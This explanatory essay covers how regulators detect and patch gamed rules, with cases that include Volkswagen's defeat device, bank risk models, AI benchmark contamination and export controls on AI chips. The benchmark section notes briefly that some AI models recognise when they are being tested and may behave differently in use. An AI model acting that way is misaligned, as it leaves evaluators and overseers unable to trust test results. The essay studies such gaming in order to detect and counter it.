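Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American laboratory tests for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog, but emitted far more of them on the road. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* traces the discovery to tests of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5, which the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned from West Virginia University. The researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's results made it unlikely that driving conditions explained such large gaps, although hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can make any car dirtier on the road than in a laboratory.

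The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) then investigated. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the company admitted in September 2015 what it had done, after the two agencies demanded an explanation. Its software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On a laboratory's rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched the official test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that nearly half a million cars had the software.

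American law bans such software, known as a defeat device, so Volkswagen broke a rule instead of gaming one. Comparing test results with performance on the road can also expose conduct that no rule forbids. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, examined the official fuel ratings of cars in Europe. The laboratory test left carmakers a lot of freedom, and according to press and industry accounts, they taped over seams in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres before testing.

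Reynaert and Sallee defined the gap between the road and the test as

gap = (fuel use on the road − official fuel use) / official fuel use

Reynaert and Sallee used 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, mostly of company cars, to calculate the gap between cars' official fuel consumption and what they actually used. A car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres that actually uses 6 has a gap of 50 per cent. The gap was around 12 per cent for the oldest cars in the data, from 1998 or earlier, and almost 55 per cent for those released in 2014. The European Union announced a limit on cars' carbon emissions in 2007 and began enforcing it in 2012. No carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it, and if they had left their cars unchanged they would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per car. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the improvement in official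 fuel economy after the policy began was false.

A constant gap would be weak evidence of gaming, because no laboratory test matches real driving exactly. A gap that grows after a rule takes effect is stronger evidence, but it could have other causes, and Reynaert and Sallee checked several. Drivers might have switched to models with larger gaps, so they compared versions of the same model. Traffic or fuel prices might have changed, so they compared older and newer cars driven in the same month. Some drivers mistyped their mileage at the pump, so they recalculated the gap using only each driver's first and last visits. People might also drive less carefully when fuel costs them less. If so, diesel cars, which are about 30 per cent more efficient than petrol cars, should have had a larger and faster-growing gap, but they didn't. With these controls, the gap still rose by 34 to 46 percentage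 points.

Company-car drivers usually don't pay for their own fuel, so the size of their gap may not be typical. This would undermine the trend only if their driving had changed differently from other people's.

The gap grew at every large carmaker, and the spread between models did not widen. A regulator who looked only for outliers would have missed the problem. The EU's limit applied to the average of each carmaker's sales, so carmakers benefited from a lower rating on any model. The regulator also could not have relied on customers to complain. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained on balance from the gaming, even when it fooled them, because carmakers saved money on compliance and charged less. That calculation leaves out the damage from the extra emissions.

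### Plug-in hybrids

European regulators can now measure the gap between cars' official and on-road emissions, because new cars have had to carry fuel monitors since 2021. CarExpert reports that petrol cars registered that year emitted 23.7 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than their official figures, and diesel cars 18.1 per cent more. The European Commission had expected such a gap.

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or an engine, have a much larger gap. According to newmobility.news' *T&E* (2025), their real emissions were 3.5 times the official figure in 2021 and 4.9 times in 2023. For cars registered in 2024, T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official tests. T&E campaigns for cleaner transport, but the figures come from the European Environment Agency. The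 2024 cars' real emissions were 5 per cent higher than those of the previous year's cars, although their official emissions were about 15 per cent lower.

A plug-in hybrid's official emissions figure depends on a "utility factor", the share of its distance that regulators assume it covers on battery power (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery. With a utility factor of 85 per cent, its official figure is 24 grams per kilometre. If the owner drives only 30 per cent of the distance on the battery, the car actually emits 112.

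Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that a chief reason for the gap is that owners charge their cars less often than the formula assumes. Carmakers benefit from that mistake whether or not they manipulated the test. The monitors can help a regulator separate the causes, since they record energy use and mileage as well as fuel. If a car's emissions match the official figure once she corrects for how far it ran on its battery, the formula is at fault. If they are still too high, she should look at how the carmaker prepared the car for the test. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, an EU study of monitor data from 7.7 million cars, finds both technical and behavioural causes of variation in real emissions.

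Regulators may find the cause and still delay the correction. The Commission had planned to lower the utility factor on 29 November 2026. The day before, it proposed delaying the change until 2030 for cars that can travel at least 80 kilometres on their battery, though member states or the European Parliament may still object.

### Crowding just inside a threshold

When a rule applies only above some threshold, firms near the threshold have a reason to end up just below it. Economists call the resulting cluster "bunching". They estimate its size by comparing the actual distribution of firms with the one they would expect if the threshold didn't exist.

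Suppose a safety rule covers plants that store 100 tonnes or more of a dangerous chemical. The regulator counts the plants in each 5-tonne band. She sets aside the bands close to the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and uses it to predict the number of plants in the bands she left out. Researchers often use a polynomial, but a straight line is enough here because the number of plants falls by five from each band to the next.

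| Tonnes stored | Plants counted | Plants expected without the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 90 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| 90 to 95 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 95 to 100 | 135 | 75 | +60 |
| 100 to 105 | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| 105 to 110 | 45 | 65 | −20 |
| 110 to 115 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

There are 60 more plants than expected just below the threshold and 60 fewer just above it. Without the rule, 135 plants would have stored between 100 and 110 tonnes, so about 44 per cent of them seem to have moved below the threshold.

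The most common innocent explanation for a crowd of plants just below a threshold is that they chose that amount for some other reason. If a supplier sold a tank that holds 98 tonnes, many plants would store about that much with or without the rule. But some of them would otherwise have stored slightly less and others slightly more, so there would be a shortage of plants below the crowd as well as above it. The regulator can also check whether the crowd appears in data from before the rule, or from a country without it. If she later moves the threshold to 80 tonnes and the crowd follows, the tank doesn't explain the crowd.

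The expected counts are still an assumption, because nobody has seen the distribution without the threshold. Sören Blomquist, Whitney Newey and colleagues showed in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (2021) that researchers can't infer how strongly people respond to a tax from the amount of bunching unless they assume something about the shape of the underlying distribution. A regulator should at least try several curves and widths for the gap around the threshold to see whether the answer changes.

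The regulator also can't tell from bunching how firms got below the line. Some of the 60 plants may really store less, which is what the rule encourages. Others may have split their stock between two nearby sites or reported a false figure. To tell these cases apart, the regulator could compare the reports with delivery records and check whether a plant's owner has recently opened a second site.

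Carmakers have made adjustments, some small and some expensive, to get to the right side of a threshold. The United States taxes cars with poor fuel economy in steps, so a tiny improvement in a car's rating can save its maker a large sum. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found that ratings clustered on the lower-tax side of these steps. Japan's fuel-economy standard loosened in steps as cars got heavier. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) that carmakers had added weight to about a tenth of cars to reach the next step. An inspector who weighed those cars would have found nothing wrong, but extra weight makes a car burn more fuel.

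The absence of a cluster at a threshold is little evidence that no one is gaming the rule. Europe's carbon limit for cars applied to averages and had no steps, so there was no threshold at which individual car models would cluster. Looking for clusters also requires many regulated parties. Too few companies train AI models near the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations to fit a reliable curve, so a regulator would have to examine their training records one by one.

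### Better reports without better outcomes

When a reported measure improves, a regulator can check whether the outcome that measure is meant to predict has improved too. German banks provide a good test because, for several years, the same banks made some estimates that affected their capital requirements and similar ones that didn't.

Under the Basel II accord, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital for the loan. Supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time, and before approval the estimates for a portfolio did not affect the bank's capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared loans in approved portfolios with loans in portfolios not yet approved at 45 banks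 between 2008 and 2012.

| Average for each group of loans | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Recorded loss rate | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks' estimates made the second group look safer, but its loans defaulted more often and lost slightly more money. The banks also charged those borrowers higher interest, which suggests that they knew about the risk. A regulator can look for similar evidence elsewhere by comparing the figures a firm reports with those it uses when its own money is at stake.

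These averages could mislead because the two groups contain different borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had borrowed from two banks, where one bank's estimate set its capital requirement and the other's did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default in the coming year. The estimates that set capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower, which cut the required capital for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for all the loans under the banks' own models by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

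Few banks had foreseen the financial crisis, which could explain why defaults exceeded the estimates, but not why two banks' estimates for the same firm differed in a way that depended on their capital rules. The order in which supervisors approved the models doesn't explain the difference either, because they started with the best-developed ones, which were better at distinguishing the firms that later defaulted from those that didn't.

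The understatement was also greatest where banks gained most from it. Banks short of capital gave lower estimates for the same firm than banks with plenty, as did banks with a larger share of their business in loans. Estimates were furthest below the truth for apparently safe borrowers, for whom a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. There is no obvious reason why unintentional modelling errors would follow this pattern.

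It is less clear how the banks arrived at the low figures. They did not significantly reduce an existing customer's estimate when that customer's loans moved to the new rules. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell further short of actual default rates than estimates for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, since the models seem to have become less accurate once capital depended on them. They think the most natural explanation is that banks exploited their discretion, but allow that others are possible. A supervisor could raise a bank's capital requirement without knowing its intentions, but would need to know more about them to decide whether to punish it.

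In other fields, an outcome may take time to improve. A clinic that helps more people stop smoking won't prevent many cancers in its first year, so the regulator can look at an earlier sign, such as blood tests for nicotine. The outcome may also have been about to get worse for unrelated reasons, in which case keeping it steady is a success. To check for this, the regulator needs a comparison group that the rule doesn't cover.

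### Scores that bunch at the top

A test becomes less useful when nearly everyone does well on it. AI researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. On these benchmarks, the leading models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks more than five years old (54.5 per cent) than among those less than two years old (42.9 per cent).

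Ulurmak and Kurban caution that saturation doesn't prove a benchmark invalid. The models may have learned the skill, as most adults have learned to add, and a sudden rise in scores is less suspicious in a field that is improving quickly. A regulator can check, as with Kentucky's school tests, whether scores have also risen on other tests of the same skill, preferably ones with new questions.

Small differences at the top may also be due to chance. A model that answers 92 per cent of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of

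√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.4 points either way, so a ranking that puts this model above one with 91 per cent means little. Comparing the two models question by question can narrow the margin, but researchers often report no margin at all. Ulurmak and Kurban mention a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

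Scores can also rise because of contamination, meaning that a model's training data includes the test questions. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmarks. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026), OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had got into the training data by mistake. Meta's report on Llama 2 identified similar contamination.

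A developer can search the training data for the test questions, although a search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. It can then score the contaminated questions separately. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, scoring 98 per cent on the 200 that were in its training data and 88 per cent on the other 800. If the two groups are equally difficult, contamination has added about two points to its score.

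Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, but they can sometimes detect contamination from the order of a benchmark's questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) explains the method. If the order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to random shuffles. If the model is uncontaminated, the chance that the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffles is 1 in 100. The paper reports little evidence of widespread contamination in the popular models it tested. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss a model that was trained on the questions in a different order.

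Held-out tests deal with contamination more directly, as long as the questions stay secret. But researchers have found that some models can recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

### Checking whether a measure still works

Gasser and colleagues argue that regulators usually react to a failed AI benchmark by building a better one, and learn too little from why the old one failed. They propose that oversight bodies regularly review whether each measure still tracks what it was meant to. Their warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the top, a narrowing spread between the best systems, gains on a benchmark without gains in use, and contamination.

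For such a review, an agency could choose 50 firms at random each year, inspect them thoroughly and calculate how closely their ordinary scores match the inspectors' findings. A falling correlation would suggest that the measure is failing, but it also has an innocent explanation. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent error, and each has a variance of 1. The correlation between score and quality is

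√(1 / (1 + 1)) = 0.71

If the weakest firms then catch up, so that the variance of true quality falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to

√(0.25 / (0.25 + 1)) = 0.45

The test is as accurate as before, but the firms have become more alike. The agency should therefore also check whether scores have improved more than the inspectors' findings. If firms score ten points higher on average and the inspectors find no improvement, greater similarity among firms can't explain the gap.

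Gasser and colleagues also recommend using several measures and reporting them separately, because a combined score can hide a decline in one area behind a gain in another. For an automated hiring system, they suggest measuring how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it works for applicants from different backgrounds and periods. Using several measures also makes accusations more reliable. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example of 1,000 firms checks the 135 flagged firms for a second sign of gaming, with the same error rates. It would find the sign in 32 firms that game the rule and about 10 that don't, so the chance that a firm with both signs is gaming the rule would be 77 per cent. That figure holds only if the two signs have different innocent causes. If a recession could produce both in an honest firm, the second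 sign would add much less evidence.

Their last proposal is to give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which it lapses unless somebody shows that it still works. Their reason is that every measure decays under enough pressure. That may be too strong, since some measures are much harder to move than others. A carmaker can't easily lower its cars' measured fuel use on the road without making them burn less, although it could tamper with the monitors. Still, an expiry date is an easy precaution, because it shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep the measure. The main drawback is that a new measure breaks the record of past results, which an agency can mitigate by running both measures for a year or two.

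All of this depends on knowing what happens outside the test, which is difficult for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes best practices, tested methods and even shared vocabulary as "nascent". Participants said they lacked standards and often didn't know what to measure. Databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. If a regulator saw reported incidents double, the cause might therefore be only increased press interest.

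Developers often don't know how people use their models, because other companies build products on them and may not share what they see. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts that their employer can't monitor. A model may also respond differently to the same task the second time, so a single bad result in use doesn't show that the test was wrong. To show that a model behaves differently in testing and in use, a regulator would need many examples of similar tasks from both.

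Europe solved a similar problem for cars by making manufacturers install monitors that record fuel use and distance. The equivalent for AI would be more intrusive, because a chatbot's logs may contain a user's medical history or a company's plans. Rao and colleagues report that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing such logs. Some developers instead publish summaries of how people use their systems, which protects users better but gives a regulator less detail for checking a particular test result.

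## Revising a rule after it has been gamed

Once a regulator has established that firms are gaming a rule, she can reword it, move a threshold, or ban the whole class of things they exploit. She can also add a broad standard to catch whatever the wording misses, or give an agency the power to keep updating the rule. Narrow changes are quick to draft, but firms can often get around them. Broad changes are harder to evade but usually restrict more honest conduct.

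A simple model helps to compare them. If firms take *r* months to find a way around each version of a rule, and the regulator takes *p* months to close it, the share of the time that the rule has an open loophole is

*p*/(*p* + *r*)

Suppose firms take 1 month to find a loophole in each new rule, and the regulator takes 11 months to close it. A loophole is then open 92 per cent of the time. If the regulator works twice as fast, the share falls only to 85 per cent. If the regulator instead writes rules that take firms 11 months to get around, it falls to 50 per cent. When firms adapt much faster than the regulator, making rules harder to get around helps more than revising them faster.

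### Naming the loophole

The Soviet Union exploited the words "in orbit" in the Outer Space Treaty with its partial-orbit missile. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly described the weapon on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty came into force, and accepted that the Soviets had broken no promise. The two governments agreed on better wording only in June 1979, in the SALT II arms treaty, which banned "fractional orbital missiles" by name.

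Those three words must have been quick to draft, but the change was delayed because nobody can amend a treaty without the consent of the party exploiting it. The Soviet Union agreed as part of SALT II, a larger bargain over missiles, and by then better American early-warning systems had made the weapon less useful. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but the Soviet Union still retired the missiles by 1983.

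The patch also bound only the two countries that signed it, so the original loophole stayed open to every other country. American officials said that in 2021 China had tested a weapon that flew most of the way around the world on a similar path. China said the flight was a spacecraft test. It had joined the 1967 treaty but was not a party to SALT II.

### Moving the threshold for AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, to stop China from using them to modernise its military. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has since changed what it measures several times.

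| Date of change | What the rule measured | What followed | Months to the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing performance and connection speed, both above a limit | A800 and H800, with slower connections | 12 |
| October 2023 | Processing performance, alone or relative to chip area | H20, with little processing power but fast memory | 18 |
| April 2025 | Memory and connection bandwidth, at the H20's level | The government allowed H20 sales again | 9 |
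| January 2026 | Processing performance and memory bandwidth, at much higher limits | Officials turned to chips that Chinese firms use abroad | 10 |
| November 2026 | The chips' destination and who controls the customer | Too early to tell | |

A firm can escape a rule that applies only when two conditions are met by giving up whichever matters less to its product. The first rule covered a chip only if it reached both limits. Its processing performance, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was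 the same chip with its connection slowed to 400. The following spring it offered the H800, a version of the newer H100 that also had a slower connection.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection speed test, so that a performance of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. According to Export Compliance Daily, the Bureau said it wanted to control chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI". It also added a measure called performance density, a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres.

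The density threshold deals with attempts to evade a simple performance limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a manufacturer divided a chip with a performance of 16,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres into eight equal chips, which a customer could wire together again. Each would have a performance of 2,000, well under the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 20, the same as the original's. The new rule covered any data-centre chip with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would have applied to all eight. Less dense chips could also need a licence if their performance reached 2,400 or their density reached 3.2.

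Nvidia responded with the H20, which Fortune (2025) called the company's "latest attempt to make a processor that complies with U.S. law". Its performance was 2,368, just under 2,400, and its chip area was about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Nvidia had in effect taken a full-sized chip and given up most of its processing power. But the rule no longer limited connection speed and had never limited memory, and *Market Opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs Following a White House Meeting* (2025) notes that the H20 had more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100.

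A language model has to read its stored parameters again and again as it generates text, so its speed often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. In late 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which generate a lot of text before producing an answer, and this made chips that were poor for training but good at generating text more valuable. Regulatory lag therefore weakened the October 2023 rule, as did redesign.

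*The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned chip companies about designing around the limits. If they did so to enable AI work in China, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 stayed legal until 9 April 2025. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government imposed a licence requirement that day on the H20 and on any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth or a combination of the two.

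A 2018 law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public first, and the Bureau can put a rule into effect within days, so procedure doesn't explain the delay. The Bureau was also active during this time. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists updates to the chip rules in April, October and December 2024. The December update restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but not memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20.

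Nvidia was taking orders for the H20 by February 2024, so Chinese customers could buy a redesigned Nvidia chip for about 25 of the 30 months from the first rule to April 2025. The controls still had some effect. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing power, which defeated most of the rule's purpose, but the H20 had only about 15 per cent of the H100's. The H20 is harder to call gaming, since a rule with a limit implies that sales below the limit are acceptable.

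### When the purpose changes too

Three months after the April decision, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales of the H20 (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), and the first licences followed in August. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the much stronger H200 if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The government collects its share through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

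The new limits appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The Bureau now considers license applications case by case for chips with a performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Before, it would normally have refused them. The performance limit is almost nine times the limit the H20 was designed to stay under, and just above the score of an existing chip, AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900.

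This rule changed the policy rather than closing a loophole, but its conditions are harder to design around than the earlier limits. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a new one to fit. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what the company ships to American customers. The earlier rules limited each chip but not the number of chips, so they had the same weakness that clusters of ordinary computers had exposed in the 1990s.

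A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China. Since November 2023 the rules have required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader rule for chip sales worldwide. The Bureau began to rescind it on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

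The withdrawal left it unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied abroad. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. It took a year to clear up the doubt, when the Bureau issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement had remained in force throughout. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity. Removing a rule can open a gap, as a badly worded patch can.

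Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that a 132-page rule followed in November, aimed at Chinese companies that train models in other people's data centres. Sellers now need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and they must investigate who directly or indirectly controls their customers. Ownership is an easier proxy to disguise than processing speed, because a company can hide an owner behind several layers of other companies, while laboratory tests would soon reveal a chip's performance.

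### Banning a class of drugs

Drug laws have a longer record of patching. Most began as lists of banned molecules, and a chemist can often alter a molecule slightly without losing its effect. In January 2009 Germany banned JWH-018, a synthetic compound that manufacturers put on dried herbs and sold as "Spice", a legal substitute for cannabis. Lindigkeit and colleagues found in *Spice: A Never Ending Story?* (2009) that a close relative, JWH-073, had replaced it in products within four weeks.

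Listing banned drugs faster can't do much when chemists can redesign a drug in four weeks. Since the 1980s, the US Attorney General has been able to ban a substance temporarily without the full scientific review, but only after giving 30 days' notice. Even if the authorities spotted each new drug on the day it appeared, banning it would take about as long as designing its replacement.

Regulators can instead ban a family of molecules in advance. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned every substance that differs from fentanyl, a powerful opioid, in one or more of five specified ways. China, where many of these variants came from, banned them as a class in May 2019. The US Government Accountability Office (2021) found that police and customs encounters with such variants fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019.

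The class ban largely stopped sellers from inventing new fentanyls. But it did not reduce the harm from opioids, because fentanyl itself, which was already illegal without a prescription, was cheap and plentiful. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 71,000 in 2021.

Chemists also moved to another family of opioids, the nitazenes, which a Swiss company developed in the 1950s but never sold as medicines. Some are stronger than fentanyl, but their structure is different enough to fall outside a ban on fentanyl variants. All seven new synthetic opioids that the European Union Drugs Agency recorded in 2024 were nitazenes. Britain and China banned nitazenes as a class in 2025, and toxicologists have since found another family, the orphines, in drug samples.

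Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that regulation often moves harm elsewhere instead of removing it. The paper offers no data, but opioids fit the argument well. More encouragingly, the agency counted 101 new drugs of all kinds across Europe in 2014 and 47 in 2024, and it attributes the fall partly to controls in the countries that make them. Class bans probably increase *r*, since finding a new family is harder than altering one molecule, but they don't make it infinite. Germany banned synthetic cannabinoids by their core structures in late 2016, and within months sellers had a compound with a core that the law didn't list.

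A class ban also covers substances that nobody has tested. Some fentanyl variants may have no effect on people, and others might be useful as medicines or antidotes. Scientists objected that the ban made these much harder to study.

### Catch-all standards

A legislature can use a standard instead of defining a family of drugs. The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 treats a substance as illegal if its structure and effect are "substantially similar" to those of a tightly restricted drug and the seller intends people to consume it.

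Sellers responded to the Act's wording on human consumption by labelling stimulants as "bath salts" or "plant food" and printing "not for human consumption" on the packet. Prosecutors could often prove that the label was a sham, but only case by case, with chemists testifying on both sides about how similar the drug was to a banned one. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET because the chemists disagreed so much that an ordinary person could not have known whether the Act covered it.

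Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016, which bans the supply of any substance for its psychoactive effect but exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. Sellers can no longer avoid the law by altering the molecule. A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling such drugs openly, though some of the trade had moved to street dealers. Defendants then turned to the exemptions. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because doctors use it as a medicine. The Court of Appeal later rejected that defence, and in 2023 the government banned possession of nitrous oxide by name.

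The 2022 chip rule also contained a catch-all for items elsewhere on the control list that met the same performance limits as the named categories of chips and computers. Exporters said this was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, since a company would have to check every product it sold. One exporter estimated that the new rules affected tens of millions of components and other items. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the catch-all with nine named categories.

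A catch-all rule is fairer when it depends on something the regulated party knows than when it requires a search through everything the party sells. Someone who sells a new stimulant as plant food usually knows why customers want it, but a company that exports routers may not know that one of them contains a chip above the limit.

### Training-compute thresholds

Laws on AI models face a version of the chip problem when they set thresholds by the amount of computing used for training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while American rules have mostly used 10²⁶, starting with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. That order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that any such threshold will soon cover both too much and too little, because computing gets cheaper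 and algorithms get better.

Suppose 10²⁵ operations cost $20 million when a rule takes effect, and the price halves every two years. Suppose also that every eight months better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability, roughly the rate researchers at Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024.

| Years after the rule | Price of 10²⁵ operations | Operations needed to match the original model | Price of matching it |
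|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | 10²⁵ | $20 million |
| 2 | $10 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.25 million |
| 4 | $5 million | 1.6 × 10²³ | $78,000 |

The last column falls by a factor of 256 in four years. This is plausible, since the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy fell by a factor of 200 between 2017 and 2021, from $1,000 to $5.

The second column is the source of over-inclusion. A threshold that once covered a few leading companies comes to cover many ordinary ones, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The third column is the source of under-inclusion, since a developer can stay far below the threshold and still build a model as capable as the ones the rule was written for. Raising the threshold would fix over-inclusion but worsen under-inclusion, and lowering it would do the reverse.

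Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on the rule's purpose. The AI Act defines its target by comparison with the most advanced models available, so its threshold should rise as those models improve. A rule meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons addresses a fixed danger, so its threshold should fall, at least until there are better defences against such weapons. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, so a regulator with both aims also needs a test of what models can do. The European Commission can already apply such a test to models below the Act's threshold.

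Jurisdictions also differ in who can change the number. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. Biden's order left the definition to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, a state department must send the legislature recommended updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

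### Rules designed to change

Delegated acts are one tool of adaptive regulation, in which legislators plan from the start for a rule to change. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) argues for this approach because nobody can write a permanent rule for AI when new abilities appear that no one predicted. He would keep basic rights and liability in primary law, where they are hard to change, and move technical thresholds into secondary law. Regulators would receive a continuous flow of data, and national authorities or the Commission could start a review when a metric passed a set level.

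Schrepel checked eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against 14 signs of adaptability. About three-quarters required collecting some data on the law's effects, but only one required real-time monitoring. Reviews usually came every three to five years, and in all eight laws only the Commission could start a revision. The AI Act requires yearly reviews of its lists of banned and high-risk uses, which is more frequent than most. But the Commission isn't required to propose wider changes when a technological breakthrough calls for them.

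The value of a scheduled review depends on the people who carry it out. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends regular reviews but acknowledges that American agencies often treat the existing ones as a formality. An expiry date puts more pressure on reviewers. The 2018 ban on fentanyl variants was due to expire after two years. When Congress extended the ban in 2020, it also ordered the study that produced the figures on police encounters. Congress then renewed the ban several more times, usually close to the deadline, and made it permanent in July 2025. The expiry date forced somebody to collect evidence, but it also left people unsure for seven years whether the ban would last.

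Some rules can adjust without a new decision. Kaal's *Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry* gives the example of contingent capital, which is debt that turns into shares when a bank gets into trouble, adding to the bank's cushion against losses. The cap on chip exports to China also adjusts automatically, rising and falling with American sales.

An automatic rule still relies on a proxy to trigger it. Credit Suisse had issued bonds of this general kind, which would be wiped out if its capital ratio fell below a set level, for most of them 7 per cent. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, its reported ratio was still about 14 per cent, so the Swiss authorities had to write off the bonds by a separate decision.

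### The costs of frequent revision

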